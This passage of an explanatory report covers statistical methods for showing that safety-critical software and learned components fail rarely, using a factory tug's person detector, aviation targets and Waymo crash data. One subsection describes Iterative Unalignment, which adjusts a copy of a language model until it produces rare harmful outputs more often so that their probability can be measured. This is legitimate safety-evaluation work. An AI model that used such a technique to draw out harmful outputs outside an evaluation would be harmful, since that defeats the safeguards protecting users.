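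Ladkin and Littlewood would reject the client's argument anyway, because the hours count as evidence only if the operating system's behaviour fits the Poisson model. They treat everything between start-up and shutdown as a single input. A sequence that long is unlikely to recur, and they don't see how anybody could show that future use will match the logs. They also report Bernd Sieker's observation that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator, so its runs don't all begin from the same state.

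They describe 95 percent confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Unless the assessor uses Bayesian statistics, this is the misreading of confidence limits that Morey and colleagues criticised. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely reaches 95 percent belief after almost exactly the same number of failure-free demands as the confidence calculation requires, but somebody has to defend the judgement behind that starting point.

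The annex is about to change. A member of the standards committees reports in a mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, that there is near-universal agreement that the annex is "not enough" but much disagreement about what to add. A draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), puts demands and hours in separate tables and adds examples of the difficulties with statistical models of software. Voting closes on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-7 ED3*.

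### Hoeffding's inequality

Some proposals for certifying AI systems use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact limit. It states that the true mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 exceeds the average of n independent measurements by t or more with a chance of at most e^(−2nt²). If the testers saw no failures, the average is zero and t equals the target p, so they need

n = ln(1/α) / (2p²)

For the tug target at 95 percent confidence, this is about 150 million demands, or 5,000 times the exact number. The gap widens as the target gets stricter, because the inequality has p² where the exact formula has p.

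Levy and Perl recommend Hoeffding's inequality for planning a test that would certify a failure probability of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, and note that it lets a developer calculate the sample size in advance. If the one in a billion is a probability per test, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests, while the exact formula requires 4.6 × 10⁹. At a million tests a second, the larger number would take 73,000 years and the smaller one 77 minutes.

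Hoeffding's inequality is so loose here because it has to hold for every quantity between 0 and 1, including quantities that vary widely. When failures are rare, the results vary very little because almost all of them are successes, but the inequality doesn't take this into account. Levy and Perl have a reason to use something more general than the binomial formula, because they average robustness scores from a tool called RoMA instead of counting passes and failures. But Hoeffding also proved a sharper inequality for such averages, which reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ when the average is zero. They could use it for their scores while avoiding most of the looseness.

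### Limits calculated from training data

Learning theory can set an upper limit on the failure probability without a separate test. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that a network's generalisation error under the operational profile equals its probability of failure on demand. They split this error into the gap between the trained network and the best network of the same architecture, the gap between that network and the best possible classifier, and an error that no classifier can avoid, for example because people disagree about how to label an image. A test on fresh demands measures the total without separating the parts.

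A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this error that the developers calculate from the training data. It adds a margin to the error rate on the training examples. The margin is necessary because the training process chose the network after seeing those examples, so the bound has to hold for every network it might have chosen. In the simplest version, with M possible networks and no errors on the training examples, the number of examples needed is roughly

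n = (ln M + ln(1/α)) / p

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln M is about 22 million. The tug team would need about 220 billion training examples, and the network would have to get all of them right. With a held-out test set, which the developers never use for training, the network is already fixed when the test begins, so M is 1 and ln M is zero. The team then again needs about 30,000 demands.

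Theorists have found much tighter bounds that replace the count of possible networks with a measure of how strongly the trained network depends on its data. These bounds are usually still looser than the limit from a held-out test of reasonable size. The best-known attempt to use them in certification is a pair of joint reports from 2020 and 2021, in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean examined them as possible evidence for neural networks in aircraft.

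The bounds also assume that the training examples come from the operational profile, but developers often deliberately choose examples that don't. A sensible tug team would add many extra images of crouching people to help the detector learn to recognize them. The training set would then no longer match the factory, so the bound would not apply. The team can still keep its held-out set representative while training on the extra images.

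### Video frames and repeated people

A camera recording at 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in just under 17 minutes. If a team counts each frame as a demand and finds no errors, the rule of three appears to give a limit of 1 in 10,000 per frame. But if somebody is in view throughout and each encounter lasts ten seconds, the recording contains only 100 encounters, and the correct 95 percent limit is about 1 in 34 per encounter.

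The same mistake can occur within a single encounter. Pai treats the images an aircraft takes of one sign as independent trials with a fixed miss probability per image, and counts the sign as detected if enough images give a hit. Suppose the tug detector misses a person in one frame out of ten and has to report them in at least three of ten frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of failing to do so is about 1 in 2.7 million. But suppose one person in ten crouches, and the detector misses crouching people in every frame and everyone else in none. The miss rate per frame is the same, but the detector misses one person in ten. Testers can avoid guessing how dependent the frames are by applying the whole detection rule to each encounter and recording one result.

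Even separate encounters may share a cause of failure. Suppose only 40 people work in the invented factory, and all 30,000 encounters are with them. The encounters may represent future operation well as long as the same people walk the aisles in the same way. But a claim about newly hired workers rests on a sample of 40 people. If the detector consistently misses certain people and missed none of these 40, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of new workers it would consistently miss is about 7 percent. Bayesian methods can allow for partial dependence between tests, but the assessors have to judge how strong it is.

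### Choosing among several versions

Developers usually test more than one network. Suppose the tug team trains 20 versions, runs them all on the same 29,956 encounters and releases one that missed nobody. If all 20 are slightly worse than the target and their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. The limit's 95 percent confidence level holds for a version picked in advance, but not for one picked because of its result.

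The standard correction relies on the chance of at least one wrong pass being no more than the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total at 5 percent, the team allows each version 0.25 percent. Since ln 0.0025 is −5.99, the test now takes about 59,900 clean demands, twice the original number. The requirement grows slowly as versions are added, and 400 versions would need only three times the original number. The correction is probably stricter than necessary for networks trained on similar data, because they tend to miss the same people. A team can avoid it by using one set of recordings to choose a version and a fresh set of 29,956 encounters to test only that version.

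Developers may use the test results to improve the next version. The correction for 20 attempts still works if they learn only that a version failed and stop at the first pass, because they could have written down in advance which version would follow each failure. If they see which people the detector missed and retrain it on those images, the test set becomes training data, and no correction for the number of versions can make the limit valid.

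*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which AI agents modify themselves and repeatedly use the same benchmark to decide which changes to trust. Its method compares an old version with a new one on the tasks where only one of them succeeds, and it divides the permitted error between the limits it combines. The tug team could choose between versions with the same kind of comparison. If two versions disagree on ten encounters and the newer one is right in nine of them, the chance of a result at least that favourable would be about 1 percent if the versions were equally good. This is decent evidence that the newer version is better, but it doesn't show that either version meets the target.

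### Stopping early and repairing faults

The limits for demands also assume that the testers fixed the number of demands in advance. Suppose the tug team plans 29,956 demands and the detector misses one person. Using the table, the team extends the test to 47,437 demands, and after a second miss to 62,956. Each number is correct for a test planned at that length, but extending the test gives a detector exactly at the target three chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5 percent to 9.4 percent. If the team could keep extending the test forever, such a detector would eventually pass.

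A team may check the results as often as it likes if it sets the rule beforehand and makes each check strict enough to account for the others. With three checks, it could allow a third of the 5 percent error probability at each. The detector would then pass with no misses after about 40,900 demands, one after 60,500 or two after 77,500. Littlewood and Wright published stopping rules for such testing in 1997, and newer sequential methods remain valid however often the team checks.

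After a repair, only the tests run since that repair count, as Littlewood argued. If the detector misses someone on demand 20,000, and the team retrains it and records another 10,000 demands without a miss, the 95 percent limit is about 1 in 3,300. Treating all 30,000 demands as free of misses would wrongly give 1 in 10,000.

Restarting the test count from zero after each repair gives every version a valid limit. But a team that keeps retraining until something passes gives bad detectors more chances to pass. If 20 successive versions are all slightly worse than the target and each gets 29,956 fresh demands, the chance that at least one passes is again about 64 percent. The team should therefore decide in advance how many attempts it will allow and divide the 5 percent risk of a false pass among them. The assurance case should report every version that failed as well as the one that passed.

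## What testing alone can show, and what prior evidence adds

At 95 percent confidence, the zero-failure formula requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to demonstrate the aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 argued that engineers could not avoid this requirement.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

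Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

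Extrapolating from the faults already repaired is unlikely to shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with experimental data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. A line fitted to this trend reaches the required failure probability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing in real time. The estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and all six assume that the trend continues far beyond the data. Developers of driverless cars have a similar trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers that trend useful for planning but argues against basing safety decisions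 on it.

Systems that receive few inputs are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month in service and testers can run ten inputs a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This doesn't help aviation, because a flight controller receives ten or more inputs every second. It helps the tug team only a little, because someone must first record the 30,000 encounters that the detector can then process in a few days.

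Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered other kinds of evidence, including redundant designs and good engineering practice. Each kind reached a limit as the target became stricter. Combining them allowed stronger claims, but these still fell short of what some real applications needed, often by several orders of magnitude.

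Other writers often cite the 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set one and say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible, so the test equipment and the oracle are now the larger sources of doubt.

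Bloomfield and Rushby express the limit as a rule of thumb. If a system has run for n hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without a failure is about one half. The rule follows from treating all failure rates as equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving t more hours after n clean ones is then

n / (n + t)

which is one half when t equals n. To get even odds of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first need a billion clean hours, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies on test they would still need more than a century.

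For the tugs, the same formula, applied to demands, gives a 75 percent chance of no misses among the next 10,000 people after a test with 29,956 people and no misses. That test is just long enough to put a 95 percent upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of a miss, but it leaves about a one in four chance of at least one miss in the next ten years.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

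Fatal car crashes are much more frequent than catastrophic aircraft failures, so testing can show more about cars than about aircraft. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Estimating their rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for the first distance and 400 years for the second.

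Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now almost covered the shorter distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and they add about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They had 0.67 per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 injury crashes in total. If crashes occur independently, the 95 percent upper limit on that rate is 0.76 per million miles, about a fifth of the human rate.

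Errors in the human injury-crash rate matter more than sampling error. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo calculates the human rate itself from police reports and applies a 32 percent correction for unreported injury crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that the comparison leaves out motorways, covers cities with practically no snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. These are real weaknesses, but the human rate would have to be about five times too high to explain the whole difference between it and Waymo's rate.

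The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo with human drivers over about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to the 82 percent that Waymo itself reports. But Clubic reports that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than the human rate, so a good average across several cities may include a worse record in one of them. Waymo lists only 8.6 million of its miles in Atlanta, so the overall rate depends very little on how the cars perform there.

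The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the 95 percent upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to bring the upper limit down to the human rate.

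Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55. That implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Allowing for chance, the reduction is at least 87 percent if the estimate for human drivers is right. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that deaths fall by the same proportion.

A stricter target would take much longer to demonstrate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest at most one death per billion miles as a reasonable starting point, about ten times better than human drivers, and think the public might demand a target 10 or 100 times stricter. Demonstrating even the starting point would require three billion miles without a death, which would take Waymo almost 14 more years at its present pace.

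All these limits also assume that one unchanging system drove all the miles. Waymo's total goes back to 2019, and manufacturers typically update their cars while collecting miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable first approximation if a conventional safety subsystem largely determines the overall risk. Otherwise, the miles driven by older versions are weaker evidence about the current one.

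### Bayesian updating

Since testing alone takes so long, assessors would like to use what they already know about a system. Bayesian inference lets them do this. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of the failure probability p. The test results then change these probabilities according to Bayes' theorem:

probability of p after the test ∝ probability of p before the test × probability of the test results given p

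The new probabilities form the posterior distribution, which depends on the prior as well as on the test.

Suppose the tug assessor thinks the detector is either good, missing 1 person in 100,000, or bad, missing 1 in 5,000, and puts the chance that it is good at 70 percent. A good detector has a 90 percent chance of handling 10,000 demands without a miss, and a bad one has a 14 percent chance. After 10,000 demands without a miss, the assessor should be 94 percent sure the detector is good. If a bad detector misses 1 person in 9,000 instead, the assessor should be only 87 percent sure after the same test. The assessor probably has no evidence about which of these two miss rates is right for a bad detector.

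Choosing a smooth prior instead of two values doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses three priors with the same average failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Before any testing, these priors give probabilities of 60, 63 and 83 percent that the system meets a target of 1 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that a complete prior often adds assumptions nobody can justify, and that the conclusions are very sensitive to those assumptions when a test has no failures.

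### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 95 percent sure that this program has no faults". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method reports the worst answer that any of them gives to the assessor's question.

Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that a system is fault-free, which means that p is zero. The system then passes n independent demands without a failure, and the assessor wants to know the chance that it will survive another 10n. A fault-free system certainly will. If it has faults, its chance of passing the first n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, which we can call x. Its chance of passing all 11n demands is x¹¹. The chance of surviving the next 10n, given that the system passed the first n, is

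(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The assessor doesn't know x, so the method takes the value between 0 and 1 that makes this fraction smallest. The minimum is about 0.964, at x = 0.784. A system with that value of x has a failure probability of about 1 in 4n. It usually passes the test but has only a 9 percent chance of surviving the next 10n demands. This is the worst case because a much less reliable system would probably have failed during the test, and a much more reliable one would probably survive those further demands.

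This is the calculation behind Bloomfield and Rushby's statement that, with 95 percent prior confidence, n clean hours make another 10n likely. The statement is correct, but most of the confidence comes from the prior. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 10n demands was already 0.95, so the test reduced the chance of a failure only from 5 percent to 3.6 percent. The table shows how the result depends on the prior:

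| Prior confidence that the system is fault-free | Worst-case chance of surviving another n | Worst-case chance of surviving another 10n |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 15.7% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row the fraction reduces to x¹⁰, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The rule of thumb's one in two chance of surviving another n depends on treating all failure rates as equally likely. An assessor who won't assume even that gets no guarantee, however long the test was.

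Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general problem, in which the assessor gives probabilities for several ranges of the failure probability p. The worst prior concentrates each range's probability at a single point. After a clean test, those points are as close as their ranges allow to one critical value of p, which is low enough that the system could pass the test but high enough that it could fail later. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question and set of evidence. The worst prior for predicting survival may not be the worst for deciding whether p is below a limit.

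### What an assessor can believe about a learned component

Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 article that proofs, reviews and a careful development process can support the belief that conventional software has no faults. Removing bugs makes it more likely that none remain, but it doesn't directly show that the failure probability is below some nonzero number.

Nobody can reasonably hold this belief about the tug detector. The developers can't write a complete specification for it, and detectors of this kind keep making mistakes. Salako and Muhammad (2026) cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. The tug detector therefore belongs in the last row of the table. A conventional program, such as the laser check, might belong in a higher row.

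Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker prior belief for driverless cars. The developers set an engineering goal stricter than the required limit, and the assessor states their own confidence that the system meets that goal. The assessor may also state a lower bound on the failure probability.

Suppose the tug developers aimed for 1 miss in 50,000, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that they achieved it. The required limit is still 1 in 10,000. After a clean test, the worst prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 1 in 50,000 and the other 10 percent just above 1 in 10,000. The posterior probability that the detector meets its limit reaches 95 percent after about 9,300 clean demands. With only 70 percent prior confidence it takes about 26,200, and with 50 percent about 36,800, which is more than the ordinary confidence limit requires. (The two kinds of 95 percent have different meanings, so the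 comparison shows only how much testing each takes.)

Testing can raise the worst-case confidence only because the goal is stricter than the limit. If the assessor were 90 percent sure only that the detector met the limit of 1 in 10,000, the worst prior would put 90 percent of the probability exactly at the limit and 10 percent just above it. No test could distinguish these two cases, so the worst-case confidence would stay at 90 percent.

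A prior like this is hard to justify. Showing by ordinary testing that the detector misses at most 1 person in 50,000, with 90 percent confidence, would take about 115,000 demands without a miss. The belief must come from other evidence, such as simulation or a record of similar detectors in similar factories. Zhao and colleagues also count evidence about safety subsystems, but this supports a belief about the whole vehicle, not its neural network. For the detector alone, an assessor should probably report the result for several levels of prior confidence. If the detector passes only at 90 percent prior confidence, the assurance case depends mainly on the reasons for that confidence.

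### Staged deployment

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an approach called bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation supports the next, longer one, so a system can enter service before there is enough evidence for its whole lifetime. A type of aircraft may need assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are flying. With 95 percent prior confidence that the system is fault-free, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing support the first year. If that year passes without a failure, the total rises to 110,000 failure-free hours, which support more than a million further hours. At this rate, the total would pass a billion in five stages.

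The worst-case chance of surviving each stage is 96.4 percent if all the earlier ones went well. At the start, the worst-case chance of surviving the full billion hours is about 95 percent. Bootstrapping therefore adds little confidence in the lifetime as a whole, but it limits the exposure at each stage and lets the operators stop if something goes wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, criticises bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. He accepts it when the developers' prior confidence is justified. He also objects that early users face more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that they do, but consider this ethical because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and later experience only lowers it.

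Their reply works only if the prior is sound, and Koopman's criticism applies fully to a learned component. Without prior evidence, each stage that doubles the total exposure has only about an even chance of passing without a miss, even if the tug owner treats all failure rates as equally likely, and the people in the aisles during the first stage would be part of the test.

The weaker prior leads to a more modest plan. Suppose again that the assessor is 90 percent sure that the detector misses at most 1 person in 50,000. If the detector encounters 1,000 people in its first year, the worst-case chance of a year without a miss is 88 percent before any testing and almost 98 percent after 9,340 clean demands. The owner could accept that for one year and then review the evidence. The calculation assumes that people behave the same way in that year as they did in the test.

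A failure in service ends the system's failure-free record, but repairing the fault that caused it may make the system safer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. However, the repaired version can be safer than the old one and still have less evidence in its favour.

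### When tests may be related

The calculations so far have assumed that the test demands are independent. In *The Unnecessity*, Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this. The two unknowns in their model are the overall failure probability and the chance that one failure follows another. When the second probability is high, successes also come in long runs. In the extreme case, the system repeats its first result forever, so a system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would pass a test of any length with a probability of 0.9999.

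Salako and Zhao give an example in which the assessor sees a 5 percent chance that the tests are positively related and asks whether the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. As clean results accumulate, the worst-case confidence first rises almost as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. This happens with all three of their priors, and they prove that it eventually happens whenever the assessor allows any chance of positively related tests.

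A simplified calculation for the tugs shows why. Suppose the assessor considers three possibilities:

- The detector is good, misses 1 person in 100,000 and has independent results (90 percent).
- The detector is bad, misses 1 in 5,000 and has independent results (5 percent).
- The detector is equally bad, but something about the test makes it repeat its first result (5 percent).

Confidence that the detector is good rises from 90 percent before the test to 93 percent after 10,000 clean demands. It then drops to 87 percent after 100,000 and 11 percent after 500,000. Even a good detector would probably have missed somebody by then. A clean run that long is better explained by a fault in the test, such as a labeller who overlooks the same people as the detector or recordings that are all unusually easy.

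The fall is a worst case that depends on a prior in which every detector with related results is also a bad one, so it isn't a reason to avoid long tests. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results in which the problem is much smaller if the assessor has some belief that the software is fault-free, but an assessor can't justify that belief for the tug detector. If a record is suspiciously perfect, the team should check the test itself. The tug team could insert recordings of people the detector is known to miss and see whether the labellers catch those misses.

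*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to tests with failures. In some scenarios, a run with no failures gives less confidence than a run with some. One likely reason is that isolated failures show that tests do not keep succeeding merely because earlier ones did. But each additional failure means that the system needs significantly more testing to support the same claim.

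### When the log doesn't say what kind of failure occurred

The log of the driverless car's safety monitor listed misses and false alarms separately, but some operational logs record only that a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026) ask whether an assessor can safely use such a log by taking the worst case over the priors.

In one example, the assessor is 90 percent sure that the monitor's total failure probability is at most about 1.1 in 10 billion per classification, and needs 95 percent confidence in a looser limit. If the log contains no failures, it makes no difference whether the assessor distinguishes misses from false alarms. The distinction matters if the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was, and who believes that neither kind can be rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵, needs about 10 trillion further successes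 to regain 95 percent confidence. An assessor who ignores the kind of failure would conclude that about a thousandth as many are enough.

The result is even more extreme if the assessor sets a lower bound only on the total failure probability. The worst-case prior can then include a good monitor that makes only one kind of mistake. A single logged failure of the other kind rules out that monitor, so the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes can restore it.

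The size of these gaps depends on very pessimistic priors and very small floors, and Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative. But the direction of the error matters, because taking the worst case over the priors doesn't make an analysis conservative if it leaves out something relevant about the failures. When the log doesn't record each failure's kind, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms and using the lowest. For two failures, the assessor would consider two misses, two false alarms, and one of each.

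The tug team can avoid the problem by recording misses and false alarms separately from the start.

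## Estimating rare failures by simulation and perturbation

Most of the 30,000 encounters in the tug test are easy, such as somebody walking upright down a bright aisle, and each success on these tells the team very little. Some methods try to learn more from each test by running the detector mostly on hard cases. Others use its confidence scores as well as its right and wrong answers. Many of these methods need a simulator, because hard cases don't occur on demand in a working factory.

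### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw hard cases more often than they occur in operation and then correct for having done so. With P(x) as before the chance of demand x in operation, let Q(x) be the chance that the testers draw it. Multiplying and dividing each term of the formula for the failure probability by Q(x) gives

p = Σ P(x) · F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · F(x)

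The last sum is an average over demands drawn from Q, in which each failure is weighted by P(x)/Q(x). To estimate it, the testers draw n demands from Q, add up the weights of the failures and divide by n. The estimate is correct on average for any Q that gives a nonzero probability to every demand on which the component can fail.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in the invented factory's aisles is crouching, and the detector misses 5 percent of crouching people and nobody else. Its failure probability is 1 in 20,000. A simulator that copies the factory would produce about ten crouching people in 10,000 encounters and probably no misses.

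The team instead makes half of the simulated people crouch, so each crouching person has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. The 10,000 encounters now include about 5,000 crouching people and 250 misses. The weights of the misses add up to 0.5, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated miss rate of 1 in 20,000. The standard error is about 6 percent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about five million encounters to be as precise.

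The ideal Q would draw only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in operation. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would be enough to calculate p. But constructing this Q requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate it.

### Failures that the sampler doesn't reach

Suppose the detector also misses everyone who carries a sheet of polished steel. These people make up 1 in 5,000 of those the tugs meet, and none of them crouches. The true failure probability is then 1 in 4,000, two and a half times the target. The simulation includes about 5,000 people who aren't crouching, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of them carries steel. If none does, the estimate is still about 1 in 20,000, with the same small standard error, and the team can't tell from the results that the detector has this second kind of failure.

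Concentrating even more on the expected failures makes this worse. If 99 percent of the simulated people crouch, the standard error falls to about 4 percent, but the chance of including nobody with a steel sheet rises to 98 percent. If one appears, that person's weight of about 100 pushes the estimate up to 1 in 100. The estimates average to the correct value over many campaigns, but the team runs only one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

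An upper confidence limit must allow for such failures. If half of the 10,000 simulated people crouch and the other 5,000 encounters produce no misses, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of missing somebody who isn't crouching is about 1 in 1,700. Ten thousand plain encounters without a miss would limit the overall failure probability to about 1 in 3,300. Importance sampling therefore measures the expected failures very precisely, but here it gives a weaker limit on the unexpected ones. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of samples, which an assurance case needs because a small standard error can be misleading.

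### Neural bridge sampling and later methods

Adaptive methods search for failures, so testers do not have to guess where they are. They usually need a score that shows how close each demand came to failure. For the tug, this could be the detector's confidence that a person is present, measured at the deadline for reporting the person.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed a method that approaches the failures through a series of increasingly dangerous distributions:

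1. Draw a set of demands from the assumed operational profile and simulate each one.
2. Define a more dangerous distribution by reducing the probability of each demand according to how far it is from failure. The algorithm chooses the size of the reduction so that the new distribution still overlaps the old one.
3. Resample the demands using the new probabilities, which produces more copies of those closest to failure.
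4. Move each copy in small random steps, guided by the slope of the safety score, so that the copies spread out.
5. Train a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that maps the samples to a standard bell curve. This increases the overlap between successive distributions.
6. Use the overlap to estimate how much total probability the new distribution retains from the old one.
7. Repeat from step 2 until a chosen share of the samples are failures, then multiply that share by all the ratios from step 6.

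The multiplication replaces one tiny probability with several moderate ones that are easier to estimate. For example, five factors of one tenth give 1 in 100,000.

Sinha and colleagues gave each method they compared the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. For a simulated rocket landing that failed about once in 43,000 attempts, the typical error in the estimated failure rate was about 10 percent with neural bridge sampling and 105 percent with plain sampling. They also compared two car-racing networks with nearly equal average scores and found that one did extremely badly about 2.6 times as often as the other.

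A further experiment used a controller that drives a toy car up a hill. Its developers had formally verified it for starts from rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller failed about once in 62,500 runs. The failures lay in an irregular region that was hard to explore, and two simpler adaptive methods had larger typical errors (62 and 74 percent) than plain sampling (49 percent). Neural bridge sampling reduced the error to 31 percent.

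More recent work addresses failures that lie in several separate regions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses a mixture of normalizing flows. For simulators that require a lot of computation, *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) guides the sampling with an approximation that requires less.

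The tug target lies within the range tested in 2025, but the aviation figure of one in a billion is far outside it. The search also works best when near misses surround the failures. A person either carries a steel sheet or doesn't, so there may be no series of increasingly dangerous encounters leading to the people the detector misses.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, at random using probabilities that it computes. The same prompt can therefore produce many different outputs, a few of which may be harmful. Yang and colleagues estimate how often a specified rare output occurs for a fixed prompt. Their problem is easier than the tug team's in one respect, because the model supplies the exact probability of any output. Nobody can calculate the exact probability of an encounter in a factory. (How often users will enter a given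 prompt is still unknown.)

Iterative Unalignment adjusts the parameters of a copy of the model until the copy produces the rare output more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the algorithm adjusts this penalty when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. The testers then sample from the copy and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token, so if the two models' probabilities differ by 10 percent in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000.

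Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and compared the results with independent reference values. It was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million in their most easily verified setting. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95 percent of repeated estimates had errors of no more than 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 16. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but it isn't an upper confidence limit.

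Other methods have worked at higher probabilities. Yang and colleagues report that Angell and colleagues improved sampling efficiency 10 to 20 times for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000, but needed examples of those outputs to begin. When Yang and colleagues tried a method by Dorman and colleagues on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none. Yang and colleagues tested models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes so many samples. We don't yet know how well their method works on much larger models.

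### RoMA and gRoMA

RoMA estimates how often a small random disturbance makes a network misclassify a particular image. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, had accidental disturbances in mind, such as scratches on a lens, and not deliberate attacks. They avoid importance sampling because a few samples with large weights can distort the result. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of one image, for example 1,000, and change the pixels of each copy by random amounts up to a fixed maximum.
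2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence score it gives to any wrong class.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal curve. If they don't, apply the Box-Cox transformation, which rescales them using a suitable power, and test again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
4. Fit a normal curve and calculate how much of it lies above a chosen threshold.

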